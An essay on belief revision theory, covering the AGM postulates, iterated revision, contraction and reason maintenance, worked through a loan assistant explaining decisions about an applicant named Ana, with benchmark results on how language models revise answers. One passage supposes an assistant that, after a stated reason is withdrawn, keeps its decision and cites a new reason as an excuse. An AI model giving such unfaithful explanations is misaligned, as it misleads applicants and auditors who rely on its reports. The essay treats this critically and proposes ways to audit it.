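Closure, Success and Consistency together require the assistant to accept that Ana's contract is permanent and give up the belief that it is fixed-term. The assistant must also give up the explanation "I declined Ana because her contract is fixed-term", since a "because" sentence implies both of its parts. If the entry in the file led to the refusal, the assistant can still say that it declined her because her file listed the contract as fixed-term.

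The postulates require little else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule that satisfies them: when new information contradicts the old beliefs, keep only the new information and its consequences. An assistant that followed this rule would learn that Ana's contract is permanent and forget everything else, including her savings and the lender's rules. AGM is meant to preserve old beliefs, but its postulates guarantee this only when the new information doesn't contradict them.

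### Ranking the possibilities

The same theory has a more intuitive form, which uses possible worlds, complete descriptions of how things might be. The agent ranks the worlds by plausibility, and some may tie. It believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible ones. When it learns $p$, it sets aside the worlds where $p$ is false and looks for the most plausible of the rest:

$$[K*p] = \min\nolimits_{\leq}\,[p]$$

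Here $[p]$ is the set of worlds where $p$ is true, and $[K*p]$ is the set of worlds that fit the new beliefs. Adam Grove proved in 1988 that a construction of this kind matches the postulates. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) describes a version by Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon for languages with finitely many basic statements. In this version, a way of revising beliefs satisfies the postulates exactly when a ranking like this determines the result for every starting set of beliefs. The ranking must compare any two worlds and contain no cycles, although cycles can occur in some other logics.

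For Ana's contract and savings, there are four worlds. Two assistants might rank them as follows, with 0 for the most plausible.

| World | Trusting assistant | Suspicious assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term contract, small savings | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent contract, small savings | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed-term contract, large savings | 1 | 2 |
| Permanent contract, large savings | 2 | 1 |

In April, both assistants believe Ana has a fixed-term contract and small savings. When the document arrives, the trusting assistant moves to the best world with a permanent contract and still believes her savings are small. For the suspicious assistant, two worlds with a permanent contract tie for best, so it no longer has a view on her savings. It suspects that a clerk who got one entry wrong may have got another wrong too. Both revisions satisfy all eight postulates, so anyone who thinks one of them is bad needs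 an argument about how clerks make mistakes in files, not just logic.

### Two pieces of evidence in a row

After the document, the assistant needs a new ranking for whatever it learns next, and the eight postulates determine only which worlds come top. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates in the 1990s to deal with repeated revision:

- **DP1:** if $q \vdash p$, then $(K*p)*q = K*q$. A more specific report makes an earlier, vaguer one redundant. An assistant that learns "permanent" and then "permanent and full-time" ends up where the longer report alone would have taken it.
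- **DP2:** if $q \vdash \neg p$, then $(K*p)*q = K*q$. A later report cancels an earlier one that it contradicts. An assistant that learns "permanent" and then "fixed-term after all" ends up as if it had never heard "permanent".
- **DP3:** if $K*q \vdash p$, then $(K*p)*q \vdash p$. Suppose the news that Ana is a civil servant would have convinced the assistant that her contract is permanent. If it already knows this from the document, the news must not change its mind.
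- **DP4:** if $K*q \not\vdash \neg p$, then $(K*p)*q \not\vdash \neg p$. Suppose the news that the file belongs to someone else would have left the assistant with no view on Ana's contract. If it has already learned "permanent", the same news must not convince it that the contract is not permanent.

The online notes *Darwiche & Pearl (1997)* give the equivalent conditions on the ranking. When the agent learns $p$, the worlds where $p$ is true keep their order relative to each other, and so do the worlds where $p$ is false. If a world where $p$ is true was ahead of a world where $p$ is false, it stays ahead, and if the two were tied, it does not fall behind.

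DP2 caused trouble at first. In the original AGM notation, an agent's present beliefs fully determine how it will revise them. Freund and Lehmann show in a few lines that DP2 is then impossible to satisfy:

1. Revise $K$ by a contradiction, $\bot$. By Success and Closure, the result contains every sentence, whatever $K$ was.
2. Any $q$ implies the negation of a contradiction, so DP2 gives $(K*\bot)*q = K*q$.
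3. The left side doesn't depend on $K$, so the right side can't either. All agents would have the same beliefs after learning $q$.
4. But if $q$ is a trivial truth, Inclusion and Vacuity require every consistent agent to keep the beliefs it had, and agents differ in their beliefs.

Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2020) describe Darwiche and Pearl's 1997 solution, which lets revision act on epistemic states instead of sets of beliefs. An epistemic state includes the ranking as well as the beliefs. An auditor can therefore find that two assistants give identical answers to every question about Ana today but react differently to the same document tomorrow, and both can be justified.

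Satisfying all twelve postulates still allows some odd behaviour. If the trusting assistant learns that Ana's contract is permanent, it could move only the best permanent world to the top or move every permanent world above every fixed-term one.

| World | April | After a small shift | After a large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term contract, small savings | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Permanent contract, small savings | 1 | 0 | 0 |
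| Fixed-term contract, large savings | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Permanent contract, large savings | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Then a bank statement shows that Ana's savings are large. After the large shift, the assistant still believes that her contract is permanent. After the small shift, her contract is fixed-term in the best remaining world, so the assistant goes back to calling it fixed-term, although the bank statement has nothing to do with her contract. This relapse is a fault, but it violates none of the twelve postulates.

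DP2 can also require too much. Suppose the document shows that the contract is permanent and full-time, and Ana's employer then writes that "permanent" was a typing error. DP2 requires the assistant to act as if it had never read the document, so it must also forget "full-time", which nobody has questioned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide disagreement about how rankings should change, and examples like these help to explain it.

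### What one conversation can show

An auditor can detect some violations in a single conversation by asking the assistant about Ana's contract and savings, giving it the document and asking again. If the assistant still calls the contract fixed-term, it has violated Success. If it calls the contract both permanent and fixed-term, it has violated Consistency.

To test Vacuity and Inclusion, the auditor needs to give the assistant information that is consistent with its existing beliefs, such as that Ana cycles to work. If the assistant then drops its belief about her savings, it violates Vacuity. If it concludes that she is careful with money, it violates Inclusion, unless its earlier beliefs already implied that cyclists are careful with money.

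Closure is harder to test fairly, because an assistant that never mentions a consequence may still accept it when asked. Working out all the consequences is also too much to expect of anyone. According to *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), AGM revision is in general co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of beliefs.

An auditor can't test Extensionality, Superexpansion and Subexpansion with a single conversation because, as Freund and Lehmann point out, each concerns revisions of the same $K$ by different pieces of information. The auditor therefore has to copy the conversation as it stood before the document arrived and continue each copy differently. In one copy the document could read "permanent and full-time", and in another "full-time and permanent". The Darwiche-Pearl postulates also need separate copies. To test DP2, one copy gets "permanent" followed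 by "fixed-term after all", while another gets only "fixed-term after all".

Nobody can do this with people, because they remember the first version when they hear the second. It is easy with a language model if the auditor has access to the same version of the model. Each branch needs several runs, since a difference between branches means little if the runs within a branch differ just as much.

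An ordinary record contains only what actually happened. Suppose the assistant corrects Ana's contract after the document arrives and also stops describing her savings as small. That would be wrong if it had the trusting assistant's ranking in April and right if it had the suspicious one's, but the record doesn't show which it had. So a single changed explanation rarely proves a violation. The clear exceptions are when an assistant ignores evidence it should accept, contradicts itself afterwards, or drops or adds beliefs after learning something harmless.

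### Whether to accept new information

Success is the most controversial of the eight postulates. Falakh and colleagues state that the theory assumes new information is correct beyond any doubt, which a lender can rarely assume about what applicants send in. Ana's document could be a forgery, and an unsigned message about her contract deserves less trust than a letter from her employer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several rules that don't require an agent to always accept new information. In credibility-limited revision, the agent revises in the normal way if the information is credible and otherwise changes nothing. In screened revision, which Makinson proposed in 1997, the agent protects a set of core beliefs and rejects anything that conflicts with them. In selective revision, the agent can accept part of the new information.

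It is hard to say which corrections a system should refuse. Hu observes in *One Axis, No Brake* that if a language model changes its answer under pressure from other models, the change does harm exactly when the original was right. To block only the harmful changes, a model would have to know when it was right. A document helps because the assistant can check it against something other than its own confidence, such as the employer's records.

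Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, ask which postulates suit a whole body of explanations. They describe a classifier with a list of rules. Some rules record the classifier's answers in particular cases, and others are general explanations, such as "decline applicants with fixed-term contracts and small savings". Users can propose more rules as feedback. The weight given to this feedback should depend on who gives it and when.

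| | Development | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives feedback | one user, such as a developer | a small group | a large group |
| Trust in feedback | credulous | balanced | sceptical |
| Success | suitable | weaker versions only | weaker versions only |
| Inclusion | needs a new version | needs a new version | a weaker version |
| Consistency | a weaker version | a weaker version | a weaker version |
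| Relevance | suitable | suitable | suitable |
| Uniformity | suitable | suitable | suitable |

The weaker versions of Success let the system accept feedback completely or not at all, accept it only if it fits the existing rules, or accept part of it. Rago and Martinez warn that partial acceptance can introduce bias, for instance if a rule ends up applying to just one ethnic group. The weaker version of Consistency requires only that feedback not make a consistent list inconsistent. Feedback doesn't have to repair existing conflicts.

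Inclusion matters more for a list of rules than for AGM's belief sets. A list doesn't contain all of its consequences, so Inclusion limits what the system may add even when the feedback conflicts with the list. Rago and Martinez find this too strict during development. Suppose a developer objects that a fixed-term contract is harmless if it outlasts the loan. A sensible response is to narrow the old rule to contracts that end before the loan does, but Inclusion forbids this because the narrowed rule was neither on the old list nor in the feedback.

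Relevance and Uniformity are postulates for such lists. Relevance allows the system to remove a rule only if keeping it would have contributed to a conflict. Uniformity requires that if two pieces of feedback conflict with exactly the same sets of rules, the system keeps the same old rules in either case.

These settings work better for feedback about rules than for evidence about facts. A deployed lender has good reason to be sceptical if thousands of applicants can propose changes to its lending rules. But Ana belongs to the same public, and her document is about her own contract. Preferring a clerk's entry to a genuine contract merely because the system is already in use would be indefensible. Trust should depend on both the source and what the information is about. Rago and Martinez may well agree, since they offer the settings only as examples. A system that rejects Ana's document should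 also explain why the document is doubtful, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the rejection was justified.

### Whether to change as little as possible

If a list has separate entries for Ana's contract type and her savings, Relevance requires the assistant to keep its belief about her savings, because that belief doesn't conflict with her having a permanent contract. The suspicious assistant drops the belief anyway. Whether this is irrational depends on whether it is rational to change one's beliefs as little as possible.

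In *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024) argue that people mostly want to understand why they were wrong, and that this often leads them to change more of their beliefs than they need to. In their example, Alice believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are both worried. Bob tells her that Charlie sleeps well because he has a coping strategy. Alice could make an exception for Charlie, but she might instead stop believing that worried people have insomnia, which would leave her no reason to think that Diana has it.

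Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) tested this with three groups of about 60 people in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* Each problem gave participants one or two general rules, a fact, and new information that conflicted with what these implied. In the first experiment, participants explained the conflict themselves. They questioned a rule in 83 percent of the classifiable explanations, for instance by suggesting that some worried people can still concentrate, and questioned the fact in the rest. In the second experiment, participants received an explanation from a source described as trustworthy, and 86 percent of the classifiable revisions were what the researchers call non-minimal, which mostly meant changing a rule.

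These two results are weaker evidence against minimal change than they seem. Giving up either the rule or the fact restores consistency, and the researchers acknowledge that the classical theory for lists of beliefs accepts either choice. They count a change to a rule as larger because a rule carries more information. This is a reasonable measure of size, but the postulates don't use it.

The third experiment used a better measure, replacing each general rule with four statements about particular instances so that participants could give up one without the others. Participants still changed more statements than they had to in 67 percent of the classified revisions. In the two simpler types of problem, where one change was enough, they made 2.14 and 2.87 changes on average. In the hardest type, where two were enough, they made 3.81. However, participants again received an explanation along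 with the new information, and an explanation about coping strategies, for example, is relevant to every worried person. Some of the extra changes may have been a sensible response to the explanation.

What people do doesn't settle what is rational, but a small calculation supports the suspicious assistant. Suppose that 5 percent of the lender's files come from careless clerks, who get each entry wrong 30 percent of the time, while other clerks get each entry wrong 1 percent of the time. Before the document arrives, the chance that the figure for Ana's savings is wrong is

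$$0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0245,$$

or about 2.5 percent. Once the assistant learns that the entry for her contract is wrong, the chance that a careless clerk filled in the file rises to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.30}{0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.61.$$

The chance that the savings figure is wrong is now $0.61 \times 0.30 + 0.39 \times 0.01$, or about 19 percent. "Permanent" is evidence that the file is unreliable, even though it is logically compatible with small savings. An assistant that revised only what it said about the contract would ignore that evidence.

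Changing only what new evidence requires seems reasonable as a default but too strict as a requirement. Without any limit, however, an assistant could use one small correction as an excuse to drop any part of its explanation that had become inconvenient. A fair compromise is to allow a wider revision when the system can explain how it relates to the correction. For example, after learning that a clerk entered one figure wrongly, the system might say, "The same clerk entered her savings, so I would like to check them." Anyone can verify that claim by checking who filled in the file.

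### How language models revise

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven language models against the postulates in 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. The models usually satisfied Success and Consistency but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation, which here means the stability of unrelated beliefs. When they had to revise repeatedly, they kept retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than before but deteriorated faster than ordinary chat models over several revisions. Both date from early 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

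Preservation in this sense is not one of the eight postulates. The forgetful assistant that keeps only the new information satisfies all eight but protects no unrelated beliefs. A failure of Preservation can still be a fault, but only by a stricter standard than AGM's. That standard also conflicts with other postulates in the benchmark. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* proves that the Darwiche-Pearl postulates are inconsistent with a principle by the logician Rohit Parikh that protects unrelated beliefs. No revision method can satisfy both in every case, so a fair test has to use cases where they agree.

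In an artificial problem, the designers can also decide which beliefs are unrelated. In Ana's file, the clerk connects the contract and the savings, but that connection is easy to miss. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that models make needless changes in tidy logical problems than that they revise badly in ordinary work.

Other tests have found that models change their answers both too much and too little. *DeltaLogic* (2026) made small edits to the premises of logic problems and found that some small models kept outdated answers, some became uncertain, and some revised mostly correctly but occasionally changed an answer that should have stayed the same. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) withdrew one of the grounds for an answer in a simple selection task. Ten models were right 93.1 percent of the time when the answer should change, but only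 46.7 percent of the time when it should stay the same. A model can look responsive to evidence in such a test because it changes its answers readily.

### Changing without saying so

The postulates concern what an agent believes, not what it tells anyone. An assistant could follow them perfectly when revising its view of Ana's contract and never mention that it had said something different before.

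Ana would probably notice, since she knows what contract she has. She is worse off if the lender changes a rule without telling her. Suppose her contract is fixed-term, and the lender concludes from new data that people on such contracts repay as reliably as others. The assistant stops counting contract type, and its explanations improve. But Ana is still waiting for a permanent contract before she applies again, because of the old explanation. Although the new view is right, the lender's failure to tell her is a defect in how it treats her, not in the assistant's reasoning.

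Unexplained changes are also harder to audit. If the assistant says "fixed-term" in April and "permanent" a week later without comment, an auditor can't tell from the statements alone whether they came from step 3 or step 4. The auditor could tell if the assistant had noted that a document arrived in between.

Dix and colleagues propose four strategies for explanations that no longer match earlier ones. The simplest is to highlight the mismatch by acknowledging that the earlier explanation was different and that the present case is different. To do this, the system has to keep its past explanations and compare new decisions with them. FRANK, a training system, already does something similar with people by checking their labels against earlier rules. But highlighting alone doesn't achieve much, because a system could attach "this case is different" to any contradiction.

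A better strategy is to explain the mismatch. Dix and colleagues suggest finding a training example close to the old case that shows why the answer changed. The lender could tell Ana about fixed-term workers in similar circumstances who have since repaid their loans. This isn't always possible, because new data can change low-level features in a neural network that affect very different cases. The cases that changed Ana's result may be nothing like hers.

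The other two strategies prevent the mismatch. The developers can constrain the model, for instance by adding artificial training examples that resemble the old case and follow the old explanation. Or they can ensure consistency by turning each explanation into a rule for all cases that are similar enough and using the model only for other cases. The assistant would then treat applicants like Ana as its explanation to her implied.

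Both make a system easier to predict, but they can also preserve its mistakes. If fixed-term contracts never mattered, a rule based on Ana's explanation would keep harming the applicants most like her. Dix and colleagues suggest keeping such a rule after the model changes if no new training examples are close to it. This condition removes some outdated rules, but evidence from distant cases can also discredit a rule. Dix and colleagues also expect less stable results at the edge of the range of cases each rule covers, where two nearly identical applicants could get different answers.

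Explaining the change seems the best of the four options for both the document and the new data. The explanation should also be faithful. An assistant may wrongly say that a document changed its mind, and an auditor can check by deleting the document from a copy of the conversation and asking the question again. If the assistant still says "permanent", something else changed its answer.

Announcing every revision would make the important ones easy to miss. Ana needs a notice if she may still be relying on the old explanation, as she is while waiting for a permanent contract. The lender can send it only if it has kept a log of who received which explanation.

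## Withdrawing a reason without withdrawing the conclusion

Suppose the lender had approved Ana instead, "because her brother guarantees the loan and her savings cover a year of payments". Her brother then backs out before the lender pays out the loan. If the lender's rules require either a guarantor or a year of payments in savings, the approval should stand, because Ana still has the savings. If they require both, the lender should withdraw it. The assistant could have given the same explanation under either set of rules.

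### What a set of beliefs leaves out

The eight revision postulates apply to sets of beliefs that already contain everything that follows from them. Such a closed set doesn't record which beliefs rest on which. Let $G$ be "Ana has a guarantor", $S$ "Ana's savings cover a year" and $A$ "Ana qualifies for the loan". A closed set that contains all three also contains $G \to A$, "if Ana has a guarantor, she qualifies", even if the lender has no such rule. In classical logic, "if $X$, then $A$" follows from $A$ for any $X$, so the set also contains "if it is raining in Lisbon, Ana qualifies".

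Four assistants could start from the lists below and end up with exactly the same closed set.

| Starting list | What the approval rests on | Guarantor lost | Guarantor and savings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G,\ S,\ G \to A,\ S \to A$ | either one | stands | falls |
| $G,\ S,\ (G \wedge S) \to A$ | both together | falls | falls |
| $G,\ S,\ G \to A$ | the guarantor | falls | falls |
| $G,\ S,\ A$ | neither | stands | stands |

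The assistants rank the possibilities differently, and the ranking determines what each gives up, as a defender of AGM can point out. But the AGM postulates allow all of these rankings, so the lender can't use them to decide whether Ana should still be approved without the guarantor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob believes that she will vote for it if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for the subsidy, and Bob expects her not to.

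A system that ignores which beliefs support which can also keep a conclusion after losing the only reason for it. *Syntax-Preserving Belief Change Operators for Logic Programs* (Binnewies, Zhuang and colleagues, 2017) describes a driver who believes that the 280 freeway is quicker if there are roadworks on the 101, and that there are roadworks. The radio then reports that the roadworks have finished. One established revision method, which considers only the combined meaning of a list of rules, drops the belief that there are roadworks but keeps the conclusion that the 280 is quicker. An assistant that worked this way could still approve Ana after losing both the guarantor and the savings as reasons.

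### Giving up a belief

If the guarantee form turned out to be unsigned, the assistant would lose its grounds for believing that Ana has a guarantor without learning that she has none. Giving up a belief without adopting its negation is called contraction, and $K \div p$ is the result of contracting $K$ by $p$. *The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors, 1992) gives the example of someone who discovers that a measuring instrument is faulty and should give up the beliefs that rest on its readings, but has no reason to believe the opposite. The approval loses the same support whether Ana's brother backs out, which changes the facts, or the form is unsigned, which only removes evidence.

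Revision can be built out of contraction. The Levi identity, named after Isaac Levi, does it in two steps:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

When the document in step 4 shows that Ana's contract is permanent, the assistant first gives up "her contract is not permanent" and then adds "her contract is permanent". In between, it has no view on whether the contract is permanent.

AGM has six basic postulates for contraction. Five of them adapt Closure, Success, Inclusion, Vacuity and Extensionality, so that the result no longer contains $p$ (unless $p$ is a logical truth) and contains nothing new. The sixth, Recovery, is the most debated postulate in the field:

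$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

Under the principle of recovery, someone who gives up a belief and then regains it also regains every other belief they lost with it. This seems right for someone who stops believing that there is a dollar in their pocket and then finds it there. In a standard counterexample, a reader comes to believe from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend points out that the book is a novel, so the reader gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. The reader then learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this was the novel.

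Idle conditionals cause this problem. The reader's closed set contains "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" merely because it contains "she had a son". AGM contraction keeps this conditional because the conditional does not support the belief that she had a child. When the reader regains that belief, it and the conditional together imply that she had a son. Similarly, suppose Ana's file turns out to belong to another applicant with the same name, and the assistant gives up the belief that she has a guarantor or savings. If her bank then confirms that she has one or the other, Recovery would restore the belief that she has both, even though that belief came from someone else's file.

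Dropping Recovery while keeping the other postulates is surprisingly hard. One proposed replacement, Core-retainment, requires only that any belief lost helped in some way to imply the one being given up. For closed sets this implies Recovery, although it looks weaker. Another approach, severe withdrawal, avoids Recovery but links unrelated beliefs. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there must be at least one of these beliefs that she cannot give up without losing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists finding a plausible contraction for closed sets without Recovery as an open problem.

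### Keeping track of reasons

Another approach is to store the reasons. In 1979, before AGM, the computer scientist Jon Doyle presented a truth maintenance system, a program that keeps a database in line with a list of recorded reasons. Doyle (1983) called "reason maintenance system" a less deceptive name. That seems fair, since the program has no information about what its entries mean or whether they are true.

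Each reason has the form $(I, O, c)$. The conclusion $c$ holds if everything in $I$ is believed and nothing in $O$ is. Ana's approval needs four entries:

$$(\{\}, \{\}, G) \qquad (\{\}, \{\}, S) \qquad (\{G\}, \{\}, A) \qquad (\{S\}, \{\}, A)$$

The entries for $G$ and $S$ have no conditions, so the guarantor and the savings are basic beliefs. The entries for $A$ are the lender's rules. When Ana's brother backs out, somebody deletes $(\{\}, \{\}, G)$. The system drops $G$ but keeps $A$, because the rule about savings still applies. If the system loses $S$ too, it drops $A$. The list $O$ is for exceptions. With $M$ for "Ana has missed a payment", the entry $(\{S\}, \{M\}, A)$ would support her approval only as long as the system doesn't believe $M$. Circular support doesn't count, so "she qualifies because she is a good risk" and "she is a good risk because she qualifies" can't support each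 other.

In a foundations theory of belief change, an agent should hold a derived belief if and only if at least one non-circular argument leads to it from basic beliefs. In a coherence theory, the agent keeps a belief as long as it fits with the rest, however the agent came by it, and changes as little as possible when something has to go. Coherentism about what justifies a belief is a separate view, although the two often go together.

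Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, answers several objections to the foundations theory. Gilbert Harman had argued in *Change in View* (1986) that the theory doesn't fit people, who rarely remember their reasons and often keep a belief after its original evidence has been discredited. Harman also thought that people are entitled to keep a belief until they have a special reason to drop it. Gärdenfors objected in a 1990 paper that people seldom have to withdraw a justification, so keeping track of them all would take far more effort than it saves.

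Gärdenfors also argued that an agent may not need to store its reasons, because its priorities among beliefs already reveal them. AGM can rank beliefs by entrenchment, which is roughly how reluctant the agent is to give each one up. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and then gives up the belief about the rain. The ranking determines whether they also give up the belief about the hat. With the right ranking, they give it up if rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing the hat, and keep it if he wears it in any weather. The ranking therefore shows whether the rain was a reason for believing that he was wearing the hat.

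Doyle's reply to this, the most useful part of the dispute for Ana's case, is that Gärdenfors's tentative definition of a reason works only for beliefs with a single reason. That definition counts one belief as a reason for another if giving up the first always means giving up the other. Ana's approval survives the loss of either the guarantor or the savings, so by this definition neither is a reason for it.

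The same problem affects audits. Deleting a document from a copy of the conversation works as a test only if nothing else would have been enough to produce the same answer. An auditor who removes the guarantor from Ana's file and still gets an approval can't conclude that the assistant was wrong to cite the guarantor. The auditor should also remove the savings alone, and then both. If the answer changes only when both are removed, either reason was enough by itself.

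Doyle answers the other objections more briefly. A useful program doesn't have to think like a person. Harman's principle can itself be a stored reason, which supports a belief until somebody challenges it. As for computing time, if no reason has exceptions, the time for an update grows at most with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. Revision by entrenchment can take exponentially long, but so can reason maintenance when reasons have exceptions.

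The case for storing reasons is even stronger for a lender than for a person, because the lender already has to give Ana a reason. It only has to keep what it wrote and note which facts each decision depends on, without tracing the origin of everything the assistant believes. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proves that the two theories are mathematically equivalent, so the choice between them probably depends more on convenience than on which changes of belief they allow. An auditor can read a list of reasons much more easily than a ranking of every proposition.

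### Belief bases

A belief base is a middle way. It lists the beliefs an agent holds in their own right, and everything else the agent believes follows from that list. The starting lists in the table above are belief bases. A base doesn't need a stored argument for every belief. Contraction still removes as little as possible, but from the list rather than from the closed set, and a derived belief disappears when the list no longer implies it.

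This also avoids the trouble with Recovery. Suppose a base contains "the coin was tossed" and "the coin landed heads". An agent that gives up the first belief must also give up the second, since a coin can't land heads without being tossed. If the agent then learns that the coin was tossed after all, it regains only the first belief. The second doesn't return, because the base never listed a conditional that would restore it.

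Closed sets fit the coherence theory badly, although it is tempting to identify them with it and to identify bases with the foundations theory. Closed sets contain many beliefs like "Paris or Rome is the capital of France", which someone holds only because they believe it is Paris. Nobody thinks such a belief lends real support to the others. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) proves that four theses commonly associated with coherentism are incompatible with closed sets, and suggests that the coherence that matters for justification is coherence among beliefs that are not derived from others.

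The weakness of a base is that somebody has to decide what goes into it. The last list in the table includes Ana's approval as a separate item, so the approval stays even if the guarantor and the savings are both gone. An assistant makes this mistake when it saves "Ana qualifies" to its memory without saving why, and the mistake may not show until both reasons are gone.

### What to require of an explanation

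When a stated reason no longer holds, a system should stop citing it, but keep the answer if the remaining reasons are enough to support it. Otherwise, the system should withdraw the answer, though it need not assert the opposite. For example, the lender could ask Ana for another guarantor before declining her.

Whether a reason is enough to justify a decision depends on what else is in the file. In one version of Ben's case, his savings outweighed his fixed-term contract only because he also had a guarantor. If the guarantor backed out, Ben should no longer be approved, even though he would still have the savings.

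The lender should stop citing the guarantee as support for the approval. But if the assistant did approve Ana partly because of her brother, the log should still show that. Ana also needs to know that her approval now depends on her savings alone, since she might otherwise spend them.

The rule is open to abuse when the remaining reason is new. Suppose the assistant had cited only the guarantor, and after withdrawing that reason it keeps the approval "because her savings cover a year". The new reason may be legitimate, since explanations are often incomplete, or it may be an excuse. The lender can't tell which from the original record. The lender can avoid the problem by asking the assistant at the outset which of its reasons would be enough alone, or by treating the new explanation as a new decision.

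### Ten models and a withdrawn reason

The selection task Park and colleagues used was one of four tests of whether language models correctly keep or change their answers when part of the evidence is withdrawn. Ten open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered a question, were told that some of the evidence had been withdrawn, and answered again with the whole conversation still in view. The correct answer stayed the same in half the cases and changed in the other half.

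In the selection task, the simplest of the four, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose B has priority, and the scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C. If B loses priority, B is still the right choice, but if A's and B's scores were also swapped, the right choice would be A. The other three tasks adapt existing tests. In bAbI, the model has to work out where someone is after a series of moves, and in FOLIO and ProofWriter, whether a statement follows from a set of premises. One ProofWriter example closely resembles Ana's case. Anne is blue and kind, blue people are quiet, and kind people are quiet. If "Anne is blue" is withdrawn, it still follows that Anne is quiet.

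The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. "With reasoning" means that the model wrote a brief reason before its second answer.

| Task | First answer | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
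| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

The models almost always got the selection task right at first, so they could apply the priority rule. But the average of 46.7 percent combines very different results. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B kept the right answer 97.8 percent of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 91.1 percent, Qwen3-14B 17.1 percent and OLMo 3 7B 0.2 percent. All ten models are small by the standards of late 2026, and this task would probably be easy for the strongest current models.

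In the selection task, a model could reject B whenever B lost priority and choose the better of the other two. It would then be right whenever the answer should change and wrong whenever it should stay the same. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, the correct changed answer is always "unknown", so a model that answered "unknown" after every withdrawal would also be right whenever the answer should change. This doesn't work in bAbI, where the model has to name a different place. When the models answered without reasoning, bAbI was the only task where they did worse when the answer should change than when it should stay the same.

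Only some of the tests resemble the loss of Ana's guarantor. In the bAbI cases where the answer should stay the same, the withdrawn report is an earlier one or is about someone else, so the answer hasn't lost any support. The published FOLIO examples also withdraw an irrelevant premise, such as "Anna is a teacher" when the question is about a cat called Milo. Dropping a correct answer in these cases is a different mistake from overlooking a second reason. The FOLIO figures are also less reliable than they seem, because the test's 500 base cases are variations on 24 original problems. The selection task is the best evidence because the withdrawn priority was the first reason for choosing B.

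Writing a reason first helped on average in all four tasks, but the gains varied widely. In the selection cases where the answer should stay the same, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 17.1 to 97.5 percent, while Mistral 7B's rose only from 5.4 to 9.0 percent. Instructions helped much less. Park and colleagues told five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence, for instance by keeping the previous answer if it was still supported. Without reasoning, this raised accuracy in the cases where the answer should stay the same by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful and accurate.

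Finetuning, or further training on examples of a task, worked far better. For the same five models, accuracy on the task they had trained on rose by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points where the answer should stay, and also rose on average where it should change. But training on the selection task raised the "should stay" scores on the other three tasks by only 2.0 to 6.0 points, and Llama 3.1 8B's score on FOLIO fell from 16.4 to 5.6 percent. The models may have learned the patterns of each task more than a general habit of checking the remaining evidence. Park and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed to reread the evidence, and partly blocked their access to it, but neither experiment could establish whether the models were reassessing anything.

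Park and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their results cover half of the requirement. A model that chose B again because it had ignored the withdrawal got the same mark as one that had compared the scores. The results also don't show how often a model kept the right answer but still cited the withdrawn priority. Training on answers alone does not directly discourage citing it.

A few published transcripts show how stated reasons can go wrong, although Park and colleagues picked them from cases that many models got wrong. In one, S loses priority but still has the highest score, 837. Gemma 3 12B correctly said that the highest score now decides, but then chose X because "X has the highest score at 774", as if losing priority had ruled S out. In another, the statement "the bald eagle is blue" is withdrawn, but it still follows from two remaining premises, that the eagle is big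 and that it is blue if it is big. Qwen3-32B got this right when it answered directly, but when it wrote a reason first, it overlooked the premise that the eagle is big and answered "unknown".

The selection task could easily test the whole requirement. After the withdrawal, the researchers would ask the model why it chose B, and count the answer as correct only if it relied on B having the highest score, not on B having priority. Since the models in *AGM-Bench* often held on to retracted information, explanations that still rely on priority may be fairly common.

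## Explanations that differ because the world or the context differs

In step 5 of the loan case, Ana's contract is fixed-term in April, and her employer makes it permanent in May. The assistant correctly calls it fixed-term before the change and permanent afterwards. An auditor who treated this like step 4, where the file had been wrong all along, would make the lender apologise for a correct explanation.

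### When the world changes

Revision is for learning more about a world that stays the same. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, a chapter in the 1992 collection *Belief Revision*, Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that a changing world needs different postulates. They called changing beliefs to match a change in the world "update", as when somebody corrects a database after a company raises Joe's salary by 5 percent.

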